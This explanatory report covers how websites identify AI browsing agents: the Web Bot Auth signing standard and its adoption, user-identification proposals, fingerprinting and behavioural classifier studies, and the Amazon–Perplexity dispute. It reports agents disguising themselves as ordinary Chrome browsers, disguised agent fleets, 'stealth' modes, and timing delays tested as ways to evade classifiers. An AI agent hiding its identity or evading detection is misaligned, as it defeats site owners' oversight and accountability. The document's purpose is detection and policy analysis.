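OpenAI was signing requests long before the standard was settled. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture* (Meunier, 2025) set out the basic scheme in May 2025 as an individual proposal from Cloudflare. That version recommended the Signature-Agent header without requiring it, and recommended a nonce in every signature. By August, ChatGPT agent's requests included both.

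An IETF working group took up the subject that autumn. Its agenda for 4 November 2025 still listed the signing scheme and the key directory as separate documents (IETF, 2025). During 2026 Sandor Major of Google joined as a second author, and the two authors merged the documents. They also changed what identifies a bot from its key to the web address where the operator publishes its keys, so an operator can now replace an old key without sites treating its bot as unknown. They made the Signature-Agent header compulsory.

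The working group approved its own first version on 1 September 2026, according to the document history in the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). The text is still a draft, and Lumar lists a further revision dated 29 October. Sites already have to handle two formats. ChatGPT agent's August 2025 header gives a bare web address, while the current draft requires a label before the address. A checker may accept either form.

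### Who signs and who checks

By late 2026, several large companies were signing at least part of their agents' traffic. OpenAI signs every request from its cloud browser. Amazon's AgentCore Browser, which customers use to run their own agents, signs by default, according to Lumar. Google signs only some requests from Google-Agent and advises sites to keep checking addresses as well, according to its *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*. Around 12 October, Meta began signing a small share of requests from its personal agent, Muse, without announcing it. DataDome discovered the change, and Rijo (2026) reported it in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*.

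Most site owners who check signatures use a service to do it. Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN Security and Vercel all verify OpenAI's signatures automatically. Lumar nevertheless describes the signing standard as niche on the open web.

Fingerprint's *AI agent bots*, a directory kept by a company that identifies devices and bots, shows roughly who has adopted signing. Of its 20 entries in October 2026, nine were labeled "Signed", including ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's always-on personal agent dots, xAI's Grok Bot and the Chinese-founded Manus. Two were "Verified", and the other nine were "Unknown", including Muse, three versions of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor.

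OpenAI appears on both sides of that list, so the difference depends more on the product than on the company's attitude to identification. ChatGPT agent works in a browser on OpenAI's machines, where OpenAI can keep the private key secret. Claude Code and Codex often run in a terminal on a customer's computer. If a developer included its private key in a downloadable program, a user could extract the key and sign any request in the developer's name. "Unknown" refers only to identification by signature. When Codex runs in OpenAI's cloud, its IP address may still identify the company.

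An agent may sign only some of its requests. Maynard notes in *Des agents silencieux sont déjà présents sur votre site*, a post for the content delivery network Akamai, that dots signs its requests when it works in OpenAI's cloud but not when it works on a customer's own computer. A site could therefore receive two visits from the same customer's agent and be able to verify only one.

### Why a missing signature is weak evidence

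Human visitors and most bots do not sign their requests. Meunier and Major conclude that a site learns nothing about the sender from a missing signature, not even whether the sender is automated. An unsigned request might come from a person, a coding agent on a laptop, a developer's internal agent, an impostor, or a genuine Google-Agent whose request Google did not sign.

If a visitor claims to be a particular agent, a missing signature is evidence against the claim, and that evidence is stronger the more often the real agent signs its requests. Suppose a visitor calls itself Google-Agent and, before checking for a signature, a site owner thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false. If Google signed 30% of that agent's requests (an invented figure), 70% of genuine visits would have no signature, as would practically all false ones. A missing signature would then lower the chance that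 the visit is genuine from 50% to only about 41%. If Google signed 99%, a missing signature would lower it to about 1%.

The reasoning works only when a request includes a claim to test. Without its signature, ChatGPT agent's visit to Willison's site would have looked like a person using Chrome. A signature can be lost in transit by accident, and OpenAI advises sites that are wrongly blocking its browser to confirm that their own proxies preserve the three headers.

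Some businesses have decided that they can't accept unidentified agents. Amazon blocked Muse from its store on 20 September 2026, complaining that the agent had not identified itself and appeared to store customers' passwords, according to Maynard. Muse's first signed requests appeared about three weeks later. JPMorgan Chase barred outside agents from customer accounts on 13 October, and Citi, Schwab and Bank of America took similar steps the same week. Maynard points out that it is difficult to act on a missing signature alone, because an unsigned agent buying trainers for a real customer can look very much like a bot buying them for resale.

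### Proposals to identify the person behind the agent

Web Bot Auth deliberately leaves out information about the user, and several companies are trying to add it on top. The broadest proposal is Trusted Agent Delegation, from Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, the company behind the World ID identity credential. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) announced it on 5 November.

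Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* recounts Cloudflare's example of the problem, in which an assistant named Ezra runs errands for four clients. When one client disputes a purchase, the shop can't prove which of the four ordered it. When another uses Ezra to guess passwords at a bank, the bank can only ban Ezra, which locks out the other three. A signature solves neither problem, because the shop and the bank already know they are dealing with Ezra.

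The framework has four levels of user identification, and a site would choose one according to the risk of the action.

| Level | What the site learns about the user | What the site can act against |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing; it can judge only the agent | The agent as a whole |
| Session | Which requests belong to one session | That session |
| Account | A stable identifier, from the operator or a third party | One user's account, across sessions |
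| Unique | An identifier that stays the same everywhere, such as a government ID or World ID | One person |

Sites could then build trust in a returning customer even when an agent does the browsing. They could also report abusive users to the agent's operator, which would have to act on the reports, much as email companies act on reports of spam. Cloudflare already has an early version of part of this. It lets some customers apply a firewall rule to a hashed user ID, a code that stands for one account, to block that account without blocking everyone else who uses the same agent.

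The account level would greatly improve attribution over what sites have now. A site could tell one customer's visits from another's, although it might still need the operator to identify the account holder. The account level would help less with the other unknowns. The site still wouldn't know what the customer had instructed the agent to do, and an agent may do something its customer never asked for. A developer's internal agent has no customer, and at the "nothing" level its requests would look the same as those from a customer who had supplied no identifier.

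The proposal also concentrates on agents that run on machines other than the user's. Cloudflare treats agents on the user's own computer, such as OpenClaw, separately, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*. Trusted Agent Delegation is mostly a plan for now. Rijo adds that the coalition formed to develop it had not named its members. Its founders gave no timetable and intend to bring specific problems to the IETF.

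Payment companies have a narrower aim and have moved faster. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay are meant to help merchants tell approved shopping agents from malicious bots. Both use Web Bot Auth to authenticate the agent, according to Lohe and Allen in *Securing agentic commerce*. The signature only identifies the agent, while the payment network's approval gives the merchant a reason to trust it.

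Other schemes try to record what the customer authorised. PYMNTS's *Proof launches x401 so AI agents can prove who they represent* reported that Proof, an identity company, launched a protocol called x401 in October 2026. The agent passes a request, such as a wire transfer, to the customer's digital wallet. The customer approves the exact terms on their own device, and the wallet signs them. If the agent later changes the amount or the recipient, the signature no longer matches. For that one transaction, the business can verify both the person and the task, neither of which a Web Bot Auth signature establishes. The business gets no comparable information about an agent that only reads pages.

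In October, Meta and the software company Sierra published a draft of the Personal Agent Protocol, which would give an agent its own session on a customer's account, tied to the agent's key. The usual alternative is for the agent to sign in with the customer's password. Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026) calls this impersonation, because the site's logs show an ordinary human login and make the customer look responsible if anything goes wrong. Descope, which makes sign-in software, has announced Envoy, a product that supports the draft and logs the customer and the agent separately.

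### Privacy and gatekeeping

Identifying users more precisely also makes them easier for companies to track. An identifier that stays the same everywhere would let a shop, a clinic and a newspaper learn that they had served the same person, even if that person had sent an agent partly to avoid being recognised. Biometric Update raises this concern about the framework's persistent identifiers. After the IETF's November 2026 meeting, Flanagan asked why anyone wants to identify agents and what doing so means for the people they act for, in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026).

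Web Bot Auth itself exposes less, since a company's key represents all its customers. But its written protections for individuals have weakened. Meunier's 2025 draft prohibited keys tied to a specific person. The 2026 text no longer forbids them, though it explains that they reveal personal information and make tracking possible.

Cloudflare's main reply is that a site should ask for no more identification than the action requires, so reading an article might need none and opening a bank account might need a great deal. Its post also points to MOLE, a proposed protocol that would limit an agent's requests without identifying its user. The IETF working group is considering anonymous methods too. Its July 2026 agenda (IETF, 2026) allotted 40 minutes to a proposal called Anonymous Bot Authentication, as much as to the signing draft. These methods could protect a site from overload while preserving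 privacy, but they would be little help in working out who was responsible for an incident. Sites also have a commercial incentive to demand more identification than they need, and the four levels don't prevent this. Tools for Humanity would benefit if many sites chose the highest level, because its own World ID is one of the credentials suggested for it.

A second objection, made in Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, is that although anyone can publish a key, the programme that gets signatures widely accepted is centralised. To join Cloudflare's list, an operator must apply, comply with Cloudflare's policy and send enough traffic, and Cloudflare removes inactive bots. Agent Community accepts that this is quality control for Cloudflare's customers but calls it gatekeeping for the wider web. A small developer's honest agent could have a valid signature and still be turned away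 by thousands of sites because it had too few users to qualify.

The protocol works without Cloudflare. Any site can fetch a key directory and check a signature, as SeatGeek does, and the draft doesn't require the site and the signer to have a prior agreement. Lee and Elmore, in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, describe Cloudflare's conditions for verified status as modest: a bot must declare itself honestly and not abuse the trust it receives. Cloudflare's directory had more than 800 entries by November 2026 and was receiving around 50 applications a week.

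That addresses the technical objection better than the commercial one. Many site owners will never write their own checker and will accept whatever their content delivery network recommends. Cloudflare plans to make its conditions stricter by requiring operators to show that they can hold their users accountable. Bryan Becker, who wrote the Trusted Agent Delegation post, has warned that if agents that follow the rules get too little access, people will turn to ones that don't. Those agents would probably not sign their requests either.

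## Recognising agents that do not declare themselves

An agent that gives no recognisable name, connects from an unlisted address and does not sign its requests still leaves traces, such as how it opens a connection or moves the mouse. Investigators call a set of traces that tends to recur for one tool, model or operator a fingerprint. They can use fingerprints to tell agents from people, and one agent program from another. Fingerprints rarely identify an operator, because everyone who runs the same program on the same kind of machine leaves nearly the same traces.

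### What a site can observe

A site receives a visitor's IP address first and can look up which organisation's network it belongs to. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, sent agents to websites they had built for the purpose. ChatGPT agent always arrived through a single network, which belonged to Cloudflare rather than OpenAI. Browser Use and Skyvern, which run agents in cloud browsers, arrived through 35 and 34 networks respectively, because both relay traffic through home internet connections in the United States. Looking up one of those addresses would lead to a household's internet provider. The address therefore identifies a hosting company or a relay, and the person paying for the connection may have nothing to do with the agent.

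The client and the server then set up encryption. The client opens with a message called a Client Hello, which lists the encryption methods it supports and various optional features, known as extensions. The contents depend mainly on the software library that handles encryption. JA4, a widely used fingerprinting method, condenses them into a short string, and these are two that Fayolle and colleagues recorded:

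```
t13d2812h2_a01be8c064b6_ef4b9b248d72    ChatGPT agent
t13d1516h2_8daaf6152771_d8a2da3f94cd    Chrome, used by a person
```

In the first string, "t13" means an ordinary connection using version 1.3 of the encryption protocol, and "d" means that the client named the site it wanted. The next four digits show that the client offered 28 encryption methods and 12 extensions, while Chrome offered 15 and 16. "h2" is the version of HTTP the client offered, and the two longer codes summarise the lists of encryption methods and extensions. No other tool in the study produced ChatGPT agent's string. Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, and several other tools that drive a Chrome-type browser produced the same string as Chrome. Chrome's string identifies a family of browser builds that many ordinary people use.

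Some details of this message depend instead on the machine running the agent. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, found that six agents fell into two groups by the encryption method they listed first. Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based, orders these methods differently depending on whether the processor has special hardware for one of them. Moving an agent to a different kind of server could therefore change its group.

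A request's headers can also contradict each other. In Kang and colleagues' tests, 93% of requests from AutoGen, an open-source agent framework, identified the browser inconsistently, and 89% of requests from Browser Use had combinations of headers that no normal browser produces. Headers like these suggest an automation framework, the software that turns an agent's decisions into browser actions.

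The order of the headers was less informative. Each of the six agents changed the order on nearly every page it opened. The researchers suggest that the agents rearrange headers as they reason about the task. This is doubtful because the browser normally writes the headers, while the model only chooses what to click. The logging software might instead have scrambled the order.

Once the page has loaded, a script on it can read properties of the browser, such as screen size, fonts, permissions and the number of processor cores. Fayolle and colleagues found that ChatGPT agent always had a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels and reported 13 cores, while Skyvern reported 32. Every tool that ran on the researchers' own computers reported the eight cores those computers had. These properties identify a browser build and a type of machine, and the company renting out the machine can change them at any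 time.

Timing and behaviour take longer to collect. Kang and colleagues found that Claude worked quickly and steadily, Gemini slowly but evenly, and ChatGPT in bursts with long pauses between them. AutoGen left the longest gaps between actions, probably because it calls its model before each one. Skyvern and AutoGen submitted text with almost no key presses because their software inserts it directly into the field, whereas Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT typed one character at a time. These patterns reveal how an agent's software works and may also offer clues to the model. Sessions from two customers who gave the same agent the same task would still look much alike.

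### Twelve tools on the researchers' own websites

Both studies appeared in June 2026 and tested how well a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into labelled groups, could identify the tool behind a visit. Fayolle and colleagues used three simple downloading tools, three browser automation frameworks and six agents: OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome, Crawl4AI, Browser Use, ChatGPT agent and Skyvern. They asked most of the agents to open a page, fill in a short form and report an identifier from the page. For comparison, the researchers themselves visited the sites 40 times. They began 1,449 visits between 28 January and 24 February 2026 and kept 1,383.

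To find the most useful traits, they scored each value of each trait for each tool:

V = P(value | tool) × (1 − P(value | other tools))

The score is the share of the tool's visits that have the value, multiplied by the share of other tools' visits that lack it. ChatGPT agent's screen size scored 1, because all its visits had that size and no other tool's did. A value that appeared in half of a tool's visits and a fifth of other tools' visits would score 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The score depends on what the researchers included for comparison, so an ordinary visitor with an unusual monitor might still have a screen size that scored 1.

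The researchers left out the simple downloaders, then trained the classifier on 80% of the remaining 1,370 fingerprints and tested it on the other 20%. They repeated the training and testing ten times with different random splits. The table compares the classifier's accuracy with Kang and colleagues' results.

| Traces used | Fayolle and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Address and network owner | 59.6% | Not tested |
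| Opening of the encrypted connection | 45.4% | 76.7% |
| Address and connection together | 80.6% | Not tested |
| Headers | Included in the next row | 82.0% |
| Browser properties | 93.1% | Not tested |
| Timing of requests | Not tested | 85.7% |
| Mouse, keyboard and page behaviour | Not tested | 100% |
| Everything | 99.3% | 100% |

Address and connection data together identified the cloud agents perfectly but confused the local ones with one another, because they shared the same computers and network. Browser properties separated nearly all the tools. The remaining confusion was between Browser Use's ordinary cloud mode and its "stealth" mode, which the company sells as harder to detect. In these tests, stealth features often made agents easier to detect, because they produced combinations of traits that are rare in real browsers.

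Recognising an agent is also easier than stopping it. The classifier could identify both OpenClaw and one version of Claude for Chrome, but both agents got past every defence on the test sites.

The 99.3% figure applies to tools that were already in the training data. The visits were split at random, so the test visits came from the same tools and weeks as the training visits, and often from the same machines. The address was one of the features, so the classifier could partly rely on recognising the researchers' own connections. The human visits came from two Linux computers and were far less varied than those a public website receives.

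The study provides only limited evidence of how the method would perform on unfamiliar traffic. Over about three months outside the test period, the sites received uninvited visitors, and the classifier found no clear match between them and any of the agents. The researchers had expected this, because most of the visitors were crawlers and security scanners. Nobody knew for certain what each visitor was, so the result can't show how many agents the classifier would miss.

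### Six agents and seven test pages

Kang and colleagues compared six agents, 30 human volunteers and three traditional crawlers, and later revised the study with newer models. AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern all ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, so differences among them came from the agent software rather than the model. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT used their developers' own models. Each agent made 30 visits with the same instructions.

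The researchers designed seven pages to reveal different habits. One had a button that appeared only when the mouse passed over a panel, and another had quiz answers whose hidden labels didn't match the visible text. The software recorded 9 features of request timing, 36 of the connection, 35 of the headers and 108 of behaviour. In each of 30 rounds, the researchers trained the classifier on 29 visits by each agent and tested whether it could identify the agent from the remaining visit.

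Behaviour alone identified every visit correctly, but this result is not directly comparable with those of the other tests. The behavioural test had fewer groups to tell apart, because the crawlers ran no scripts and left no behaviour to record, so it covered only the six agents and the humans. The connection, header and timing tests also included the crawlers, which were very easy to recognise. The study reports an F1 score for each group, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed visits and false matches. With the crawlers included, the average was 0.74 for connection features and 0.79 for headers. Without them, the averages fall to about 0.64 and 0.70.

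The classifier never correctly recognised Gemini from either its connection features or its headers, scoring zero on both. Gemini's traces were almost the same as Claude's and ChatGPT's. Kang and colleagues suggest that the three may share infrastructure. A simpler explanation is that all three were using the same type of browser, a version of Chrome that runs without a visible window. A site owner who saw only the network traces might therefore confuse the agents of three competing companies.

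The perfect behavioural score also depended a good deal on the test pages. Only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked the hidden button, and the other four agents skipped the last page in all 30 visits. The classifier's features included which pages a visitor had opened, so it could use the skipped page as a clue. A shop's checkout has no such built-in test, and a shopper who skips a page there may have changed their mind.

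All the volunteers used the researchers' laptop, to keep the volunteers' addresses out of the records, so the connection traces of "humans" were largely those of one machine. Removing features that might reveal the machine or network lowered the average score for connection features only slightly, from 0.744 to 0.711, but lowered the score for humans from 0.966 to 0.836. The researchers could still identify everyone from their behaviour.

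A site usually has to decide how to treat a visitor before the visit is over. After three requests, the combined features reached an F1 score of just over 0.6, mostly from headers and connection traces. That might be enough to decide whether to show a visitor an extra check, but not to support an accusation against a company.

Kang and colleagues did not test the classifier on agents or versions missing from its training data, and they expect its accuracy to fall as agents change. Unless a classifier like this can mark an agent as unknown, it will label a new agent as the known one it most resembles.

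Neither study tested whether visits could be attributed to an operator. The researchers ran all the agents themselves, and every label was the name of a product. If a developer's internal tester and a paying customer had both used ChatGPT agent, the correct label for both visits would have been "ChatGPT".

### The browser update at a telecom carrier

Changes over time can reveal what a single visit cannot. For example, a telecom carrier's disguised visitors all changed browser version at once. Cequence investigated the traffic and found that it grew from roughly 100 requests a day to a steady 19,000 to 32,000 within three weeks, according to Help Net Security. The growth fits a new product gaining customers, though one operator adding machines could produce the same curve.

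The timing of the browser update is stronger evidence. The update reached about 98% of this traffic in 48 hours but took two weeks to reach the carrier's customers. People's browsers update at different times because some people restart their computers daily and others leave a window open for weeks.

Suppose that 30% of ordinary browsers update within two days (an invented figure). If 20 visitors updated their browsers independently, the chance that all 20 would have the new version by then would be 0.3²⁰, or about one in 29 billion. The traffic involved thousands of requests a day, so independent updating is not a credible explanation, and somebody controlled the browser version for nearly all of it.

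Whoever caused the jump need not be the agent's operator. A company running its own agent in the cloud would produce such a jump, but so would a cloud browser service with hundreds of unrelated customers. A program installed on home computers could also produce one if its publisher forced an update. A managed fleet of cloud browsers is still the most natural explanation, but neither the growth nor the jump identifies the fleet's owner.

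The traffic began the day after a consumer platform launched a personal agent, but Help Net Security does not name the platform. Meta's Muse is a candidate because it was among the agents that appeared that September. However, a date and a browser version are not enough to attribute the traffic to Meta.

The visitors signed in, so the carrier knew whose accounts they were using. They also completed multi-factor authentication, which usually means entering a code sent to the customer's phone, and this suggests that the customers were cooperating. By asking a few of those customers which assistant they used, the carrier could have identified the product faster than by studying the browser's fingerprints further.

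Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Cequence launches bot detection tools for AI traffic* that Cequence sells tools for detecting and verifying agents, so the company has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary defences are not enough. It described another case in which it blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts at a consumer brand in 31 days. About 82% of that traffic had looked too human to trigger conventional bot detection. Cequence advises sites to judge a session by what it does and to save extra checks for payments, new payees and changes to account control. Sites can do both without knowing whose agent has visited.

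### Personal browsers, shared browsers and updates

Fingerprinting works best on an agent that always runs on the same company's machines. Many agents now run in the user's browser, where they use the user's IP address, cookies and encryption software. HUMAN Security found that three such products made up about 87% of the agent traffic it identified in April 2026: Perplexity's Comet browser (48%), OpenAI's Atlas browser (21%) and Claude's Chrome extension (17%). ChatGPT agent, which is much easier to fingerprint, made up less than 9%. These percentages exclude any agents that HUMAN Security did not recognise.

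Fayolle and colleagues could still distinguish local agents from people by their browser properties, but they had only two computers to learn from. People on a public site vary far more, and a single session may combine human and agent activity. A customer might sign in, ask an extension to find a cheaper phone plan, then take over to pay. The address, cookies and browser would stay the same throughout, and the label "agent" would be correct for only part of the visit.

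Shared cloud browsers cause the opposite problem, because many customers' agents look like one visitor. Perplexity relied on this when it said that Browserbase's other customers were responsible for most of the hidden crawling Cloudflare had detected. Neither a fingerprint of Browserbase's machines nor a Browserbase signature could have shown how much of the traffic was Perplexity's, so settling that would take Browserbase's account records.

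Software updates make old fingerprints useless. In Fayolle and colleagues' four-week test, Browser Use appeared with ten different browser builds, and several other tools changed noticeably during the wider study. At the telecom carrier, a rule that recognised the fleet by its old browser version would have missed about 98% of the traffic within two days. The update helped the investigation only because somebody was comparing versions over time.

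Products can also merge or disappear. OpenAI moved Atlas's browsing agent into the ChatGPT desktop app. Atlas made up 4.1% of agent traffic in HUMAN Security's August figures, and HUMAN expected that to be its last month in them. Codex first appeared in the figures that month, at 7.3%, because it now had its own browser and a Chrome extension. A site that relied on a fingerprint for Atlas would have recorded a steep fall in OpenAI's traffic, even though OpenAI's products together still made up about 31% of agent traffic.

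### Whether an agent must declare itself

None of this would be necessary if agents identified themselves, but companies disagree about whether they have to. Perplexity's 2025 reply to Cloudflare was mostly about whose traffic was at issue. Its dispute with Amazon is about the more basic question of whether an agent in a customer's browser is a separate visitor at all.

Amazon says it and Perplexity agreed in 2024 to pause shopping by Perplexity's agents, but that Perplexity later resumed it with Comet's agent disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*. Amazon sued in November 2025. It accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a customer and for refusing to stop, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on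 Amazon for Now* (2026).

According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, Perplexity called Amazon's suit a "bald attempt" to keep customers away from Comet because agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising. Perplexity also says people have a right to use whatever AI they choose. In court, according to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*, it compared Comet's agent to a browser feature that fills in a customer's address. Browsers don't disclose that they have filled in a form automatically, so on this view Comet has no more reason to disclose that it has clicked a button.

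Amazon replied that an autofill feature does not take instructions from its maker's servers on where to go next. It prefers to compare Comet to food delivery apps, which place orders for customers but, in its view, should operate openly and respect a restaurant's refusal to take part. Both comparisons are partly right, because Comet acts only when a customer asks, as autofill does, but also makes choices that the customer may never see. Amazon has an obvious commercial interest in the answer, as Perplexity does in calling its product a mere tool, but that doesn't make Amazon's security concern false.

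In March 2026 a federal judge in California sided with Amazon and issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have barred the agent from Amazon's store. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals suspended the order within days and overturned it on 4 August. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* describes how the decision turned on the path that the data takes:

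1. The customer asks Comet's agent to find a product.
2. The agent takes screenshots of the browser and sends them from the customer's computer to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions for navigating the page.
4. The browser on the customer's computer carries them out and communicates with Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The court concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon's computers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. It worried that a broader reading could expose individual users to criminal liability. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's reading, according to the Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

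Comet is hard to attribute from a server log because Amazon receives a request from the customer's own address and browser, while the exchange with Perplexity uses a separate connection that Amazon can't see.

The ruling interpreted hacking laws and was expressly limited to the evidence in this case, so it did not establish a general right for agents to stay anonymous. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* reported that Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that the decision had weakened site owners' ability to set terms for agents. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

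Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had begun blocking Muse the evening before, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Muse's users saw a message saying that an "unauthorized AI agent" violated conditions that Amazon's customers had agreed to. Such a contract claim avoids the question of whether the customer or the developer accessed the site, because the customer has accepted the terms either way, but Amazon still has to recognise the agent before it can enforce them.

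Amazon's suit against Perplexity is continuing in a narrower form. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, the judge had dismissed part of the amended suit but allowed Amazon's claims about the agent on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

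## Identifying the underlying model from actions and text

An agent in a customer's browser can share the customer's address, cookies and encryption software, but a model still determines what it clicks and writes. Those choices differ between models, and researchers have trained classifiers to recognise them. A site owner might use such a classifier to identify a visitor with an ordinary Chrome fingerprint as running on GPT-5.4, but couldn't use it to find out who started the visit.

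### From labelled sessions to a name

Training begins with sessions whose model is already known, usually because the researchers ran the agents themselves. Software turns each session into a row of numbers, called features, such as the number of clicks and the average gap between actions. A learning program then looks for combinations of features that separate the models. XGBoost, a learning program used in several of the 2026 studies, builds hundreds of small decision trees. Each tree applies a few yes-or-no tests, such as whether the average gap exceeds six seconds, and each new tree corrects some of the earlier trees' errors.

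An investigator identifies the model behind a new session by computing the same features and running them through the trees, which give a probability for every model on the list. The classifier picks the most probable one, even if the true model isn't on the list, unless it can return "unknown".

Researchers then test the classifier on sessions that they held back from training. Precision is the share of sessions labelled "Claude", for example, that really came from Claude. Recall is the share of Claude's sessions that the classifier found. The F1 score combines them:

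F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A classifier that labelled every session "Claude" would have perfect recall for Claude but poor precision, and so a low F1 score.

Some classifiers do little more than count. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, put 96 one-word questions, such as "Name a smell", to 94 models and recorded how often each model gave each answer. To identify an unknown model, Parikh scored every candidate by adding up this quantity for each answer received:

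log [(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V)]

Here n is the number of times the candidate had given that answer before, N is the number of times Parikh had asked it the question, and V is one more than the number of different answers across all the models. The 0.1 prevents a single unexpected answer from ruling out a candidate.

Suppose one candidate answered "petrichor" five times out of six, another never did, and V is 20. The fractions are 5.1/8 and 0.1/8, so an answer of "petrichor" favours the first candidate by 51 to 1.

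Parikh identified the exact model from forty answers 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% for guessing. Accuracy fell by 6 to 16 percentage points when Parikh added a one-line system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts. The method suits a customer who wants to check which model a company is selling, but a site owner can hardly ask a shopping agent forty questions.

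### Fourteen models on Wikipedia and Amazon

In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) identified models using only what a script on a web page can record. They tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, two Gemini models and nine open models they ran themselves. Each model attempted 1,050 tasks that involved answering questions from Wikipedia or finding products on Amazon. All the models worked through Midscene, agent software that shows the model a screenshot and carries out the action it chooses. Because the software was always the same, differences between agent programs couldn't help the classifier tell the models apart.

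The script logged clicks, scrolling, key presses and page changes, from which the researchers computed 41 features. They trained an XGBoost classifier on half the tasks and tested it on a quarter. On one set of Wikipedia questions, the classifier identified ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite with an F1 score of 96%, the figure given in the study's summary. The average across all 14 models was between 73% and 79%, depending on the set of tasks, while guessing would have scored about 7%. The classifier's score was between 68% and 92% for GPT-5.4, and between 66% and 75% for Claude Opus 4.6.

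Timing mattered most, especially how much the pauses between actions varied, so the researchers tested whether random delays would hide the model. A classifier trained on ordinary sessions did much worse on delayed ones. After retraining on delayed sessions, it recovered most of its accuracy by relying more on where agents clicked, how often they followed links and which keys they pressed.

A second disguise, a fixed browsing procedure written into the agents' instructions, had a similar effect in a smaller test with four models. The F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.44, and retraining raised it to 0.96. But retraining requires labelled sessions of agents using the same disguise. The researchers could produce these because they had designed the disguise, but a site owner dealing with a stranger's agent might not know it was disguised.

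Changing the agent software hurt the classifier's performance more than either disguise did. For six models, the researchers trained the classifier on sessions in Midscene and tested it on sessions in Browser Use, then did the reverse. F1 scores fell from about 0.8 to between 0.10 and 0.21, roughly the level of guessing. Training on both programs restored them to between 0.74 and 0.81. Changing the site also hurt performance badly, with a classifier trained on Wikipedia scoring only 30% on Amazon. A shop would therefore need labelled sessions from its own pages, covering each likely combination of model and agent software.

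The classifier also needs a fairly long visit. Its average F1 score was 0.27 after ten recorded events and 0.72 after a hundred. Lugoloobi and colleagues assumed that the site had already separated agents from people, so these scores don't include the mistakes a site would make at that stage.

The researchers also left out one model at a time and tested whether the classifier could mark its sessions as unknown. It usually did only slightly better than chance. On three of the four sets of tasks, it did worse than chance at recognising Seed-2.0-Lite as unknown, although that model had the 96% score when it was on the list. A high score for a known model is therefore weak evidence that the classifier will handle a new one well.

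### Models and system prompts in conversation

Conversation gives a classifier much more evidence. In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) had a small "detective" model chat with other agents about topics such as customer support and negotiation. They built the agents from six base models and 40 system prompts, and collected about 240,000 labelled conversations. A simple classifier counted words, short runs of characters and punctuation, and measured message length. After a few turns, it identified the right base model 98% of the time. It even distinguished the two sizes of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS with 95% accuracy.

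The 98% figure comes from choosing among only six models, in conversations from the same collection as the training data. Adding more candidate models would probably lower it. In Lugoloobi and colleagues' browsing tests, the average F1 score on one set of tasks fell from 0.97 with two candidates to 0.78 with 14.

System prompts could help an investigator identify the operator, who often writes them. Two companies that build customer service agents on the same model will usually give it different instructions. There are far too many system prompts to collect labelled conversations for each, so White and colleagues trained a program to compare two conversations and score how likely they were to come from the same agent, meaning the same model with the same prompt. They trained it on conversations under 15 prompts and tested it on five others. Both conversations in each test pair came from the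 same base model, so the program had to rely on the effects of the prompt alone.

The study reports the result as an AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct matches against false ones. The AUC is the probability that the program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen pair of conversations with the same agent than to a randomly chosen pair with different agents. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect program gives 1.

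With one conversation from each agent, the AUC was 0.768. It rose to 0.83 with five conversations per agent and 0.943 with 50. To use the scores, an investigator must choose a threshold above which two agents count as the same. At one threshold, the program found 37% of the true matches from single conversations and wrongly matched 9.5% of the other pairs. With 50 conversations per agent, it found 76% and wrongly matched 7.3%. At that rate, an investigator who compared one suspect agent with 100 unrelated ones could expect about seven false matches.

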